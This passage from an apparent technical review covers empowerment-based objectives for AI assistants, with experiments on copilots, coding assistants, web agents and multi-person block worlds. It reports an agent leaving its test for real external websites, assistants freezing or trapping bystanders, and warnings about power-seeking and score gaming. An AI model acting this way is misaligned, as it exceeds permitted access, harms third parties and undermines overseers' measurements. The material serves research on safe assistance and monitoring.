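| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference is faster when the list of candidate goals is short and correct. When the inference fails, the assistant has put a block on the person's true goal. The person then waits beside the block. Waiting gives the assistant no further evidence, so neither moves again. An assistant that maximises empowerment would clear the block because it limits the person's movements.

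In another test of the idea, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the flags. Players landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's training included a bonus for empowerment, and 17% of the time when it didn't. They rated their control over the lander higher with the bonus (4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.6), but this difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of questions.

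The bonus was only a rough substitute for empowerment. To keep up with live play, the program tried ten random action sequences from each state and calculated how widely the lander's final positions varied. Chance can also increase this variation without giving anyone more control, so the measure works only if chance affects all states about equally. When the bonus was weighted too heavily, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which kept the lander controllable but prevented it from landing.

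### Measuring the influence people actually use

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaces the person's potential empowerment with effective empowerment, the influence of their actual behaviour. The assistant maximises

E[ Σ_t γ^t I(A^H_t; S_+ | S_t) ]

where S_+ is again the state at a random later time. The assistant can estimate this from experience with a contrastive classifier, which let the method handle more complicated block worlds and Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

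A fully predictable person would again score zero. But the assistant doesn't know the person's goal, so someone who would go left for one goal and right for another still counts as having influence. The paper proves that, over long horizons, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on the square of the person's average reward. The proof assumes that possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, that the person can eventually reach every state, and that they choose better actions more often.

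*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies effective empowerment to coding assistants that suggest the next piece of a program. These assistants often guess too far ahead, and the programmer then has to fix the code. The paper proposes that the assistant write only what is predictable and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

The argument uses an upper bound. If X is the next token (a short piece of text) that the programmer would type, its influence on the later program can't exceed the uncertainty about X:

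I(X; later text | text so far) ≤ H(X | text so far)

A programmer who types a predictable token therefore exerts little influence. The Empower method takes existing programs, cuts each at a random point, and uses a language model to estimate how probable each following token is. It trains the assistant on the longest continuation whose combined probability (the product of its token probabilities) stays above 2^{−η}, where η is a chosen threshold. With η = 0.32, the limit is 0.80. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.5, the running products are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.45, so the assistant learns to write three tokens and stop.

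Under the bound, predictable text can't carry much influence, but unpredictable text may not carry much either. For example, a variable's name can be hard to guess but make no difference to what the program does, and the assistant would still stop there.

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 competitive programming problems, with the language model Gemma 3 27B simulating the programmer. Baselines included untrained assistants, some limited to 10 or 20 tokens per suggestion, and assistants trained to write continuations of fixed or random length. Empower had the highest success rate with all three assistant models, and with Llama 3.1 8B its rate was more than double that of the best baseline. Gemma had also written the programs used for training, which may have made its behavior easier to predict, but Empower still performed best when a different model simulated the programmer.

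They then ran a double-blind study with 18 people, who spent 15 minutes on a Python problem with each of two assistants:

| Measure | Empower | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for use in practice | 78% | 22% |
| Judged more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
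| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference corresponds to 14 of 18 people. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.03. The difference in relevance could easily be chance. Because the other assistant had no special training, the study can't show whether people preferred this one because of its empowerment objective or would have liked any assistant trained to make fewer, shorter suggestions. The study also measured preferences and editing but not people's influence over the finished program.

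### The assistant's own influence

Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to increase its own empowerment would be a general power-seeking agent. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* offers a way to measure such an agent's influence. The action is the text the agent produces, such as a command to click a link. The text the agent sees a random number of steps later, such as the contents of a web page, represents the future state.

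The same situation can be described in many ways, so counting distinct texts doesn't work. The method, EELMA, converts each text into a list of numbers and trains two contrastive scores. One predicts the later text from the current text and the action, and the other predicts it from the current text alone. The average difference between the scores estimates the action's effective empowerment. In small text games with reworded descriptions, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 to 0.13 bits, compared with 0.30 to 0.44 bits for counting.

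The paper proposes this estimate as a sign of general ability, but the evidence is mixed. In WebArena, a web-browsing test, the estimate rose with task reward in three of four areas (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94), but not in shopping. Over all four areas together, the correlation was only 0.39. In a customer-service test, three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model ranked in the same order on both measures for airline tasks, which would happen by chance one time in six. For retail tasks the order reversed, because the smaller models made up invalid commands that produced many different error messages.

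Qwen did poorly at tasks on a simulated copy of Reddit but had a high estimated empowerment, because in 40% of its runs it left the test and went to real external websites. The high estimate is an error as a measure of ability, but someone monitoring the agent would want to know that it had left. In another test, the agent had to find a username and password before it could use a shop's administration pages. Entering valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (The estimate can be negative, unlike true mutual information, because it is the difference between two learned scores.) The estimate therefore identified the moment when the agent gained access, although nobody had labelled it as important.

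### When helping one person reduces another's control

An assistant that serves one person can also take control away from others. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, add a bystander to the block world. They define the bystander's loss as

D_B = J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant)

where J_B is the discounted total of the bystander's effective empowerment over a run. The reference assistant acts at random. The table shows how often the bystander lost control in 100 random five-by-five layouts for each type of assistant.

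| What the assistant can do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

One assistant harmed the bystander by pushing boxes towards the bystander's goal and then standing on the goal for the rest of the run. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing them never helped the user. When it was able to freeze the bystander, the goal-inference assistant froze them whenever they moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that this assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference, while the empowerment calculation already accounts for the bystander moving at random.

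The definition counts any loss, however small. An assistant equally likely to raise or lower a bystander's control would cause a loss in about half the layouts, so most of these rates don't establish a general tendency to harm bystanders. The 96% rate does, and the difference between the two objectives in the last two rows is too large to be chance. The estimates also simplify the definition by counting only the information in the bystander's first action and assuming that everyone moves at random for the rest of a three-step horizon. They therefore reflect where the assistant has left the boxes but not what it would do next.

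An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the user's assistant had reduced the bystander's control. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user's reward fell. This method also requires someone to decide how much weight each person gets, and the assistant has to know what actions each bystander could take.

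### From influence to attained goals

Even with only one person, influence may be over things that the person doesn't care about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study this by adding a goal G, which the person holds and the assistant can't see. *Goal revelation* is the information that the whole trajectory ξ gives about the goal, I(G; ξ | s). They prove that

B(s) ≤ I(G; ξ | s) ≤ I(A^H → ξ | s) ≤ E_H(s)

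Here E_H(s) is closed-loop empowerment over the whole trajectory. The quantity to its left is the directed information from the person's actual actions, which can't exceed E_H(s) because E_H(s) is the maximum over all possible behaviour. The next inequality holds because the goal affects the world only through those actions.

The floor B(s) depends on how well the person can attain their goals. Suppose there are N equally likely goals and no trajectory satisfies two of them. An observer can then guess the goal by seeing which one the person attained. If the person succeeds with average probability c, the guess is right at least that often, and Fano's inequality, which links the accuracy of a guess to the information behind it, gives

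B(s) = log N − h(c) − (1 − c) log(N − 1)

where h(c) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability c. If c is below 1/N, the floor is zero.

The success probabilities come from a measure that Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed in August 2026. For each candidate goal g, they ask how likely the person would be to attain it if they pursued it, C(s, g), with a discount for delay. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues present it, the person's power is

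log Σ_g C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable success counts for more. With ζ = 2, one certain goal scores 0 bits, and two goals with a 50% chance each together score −1 bit. In the corridor with the open door, if reaching each of the five cells is a separate goal and delay doesn't matter, this power is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, the same as empowerment. The two measures differ when some outcomes aren't goals, or when the person's way of pursuing a goal doesn't work.

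### A useless switchboard and a swapped interface

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct an example of each case. In the first example, a person has four possible goals and three steps, and the assistant can offer one of two interfaces. One interface blocks all four goals and gives the person a board of seven switches that affect nothing they want. At each step, the person can flip one switch or none, so there are 8³ = 512 possible trajectories. The other interface lets the person go straight to any goal. They can reach one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or never reach one, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 trajectories.

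| Interface | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Direct access to goals | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

An assistant that maximises empowerment chooses the switchboard, and more switches or more steps would widen the gap. It would still choose the switchboard if it counted only final states, because the person can leave the switches in 64 arrangements (6 bits), while the useful interface has only five possible final states (2.32 bits).

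The second example has two goals. 90% of the time, a working interface gives the person the goal they pursue, and otherwise it fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. Suppose someone swaps the connections, so that pursuing either goal produces what pursuing the other used to produce. An observer who knows about the swap can still identify the goal whenever the interface doesn't fail, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits before and after the swap. But the person's chance of getting what they want falls from 90% to zero, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0. Empowerment doesn't change either, because relabelling outcomes doesn't change mutual information.

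These examples are deliberately extreme. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which every outcome was a possible goal and nothing was swapped. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of environments. Two unrelated measures would agree only 2% of the time, not the 50% implied by the paper's comparison to a coin flip. Empowerment is therefore an imperfect but useful guide when every outcome is a possible goal.

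### How well the case for empowerment holds up

The works that favour empowerment contain several answers to this criticism, most of which predate it. The best answer to the switchboard is in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, whose measure, effective empowerment, counts only the influence people actually use. Someone who keeps trying to reach a goal through the switchboard changes nothing, so their effective empowerment is 0 bits, compared with 2 bits for the useful interface. An assistant that maximised effective empowerment would therefore choose the useful interface. This protection depends on the person's behaviour, because if they gave up and flipped switches at random, their actions would carry 9 bits.

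Effective empowerment doesn't detect the swapped interface, because the person's actions still determine the result. But a person who noticed the swap could do the opposite and get what they wanted, so the loss of control lasts only until they notice, unless the connections keep changing. The attainment measure detects the loss because it includes a model of how the person behaves, so it can be wrong if that model is out of date.

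The attainment measure also needs a list of possible goals, and Du and colleagues turned to empowerment partly because such lists can be wrong. With the attainment measure, the assistant doesn't have to guess which goal the person holds, so a wrong list is less of a problem than in goal inference, but the assistant has no reason to protect a goal that isn't listed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot could exploit the choice of list, and they don't claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective. But Du and colleagues also found that inferring the goal works better than empowerment when the candidates are few and correct, and they suggest combining the two methods. Ji and colleagues prove a guarantee for randomly drawn rewards, which supports empowerment when nothing is known about the goals but can fail when only some outcomes matter.

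### Monitoring a system in use

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a floor on goal revelation that someone could estimate from records of a deployed system. It needs two averages: the share of sessions in which people attained the goal they were pursuing, P, and the number of candidate goals that a session satisfied, intended or not, K. With N equally likely goals,

I(G; ξ | s) ≥ P log(P / (K/N)) + (1 − P) log((1 − P) / (1 − K/N))

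This lower bound is the divergence between people's success rate and the rate at which sessions would satisfy a goal by chance. With ten goals, a success rate of 80% and an average of one goal satisfied per session, the lower bound is 1.97 bits out of a possible 3.32.

The floor can be positive even when the system always gives people the wrong thing. It is 0.15 bits if the success rate is zero but each session satisfies one of the other goals, so anyone who uses the floor also has to look at the success rate. They also need to know which goal each person was pursuing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the floor only for monitoring, because a system rewarded for its own score would learn to distort the measurement.
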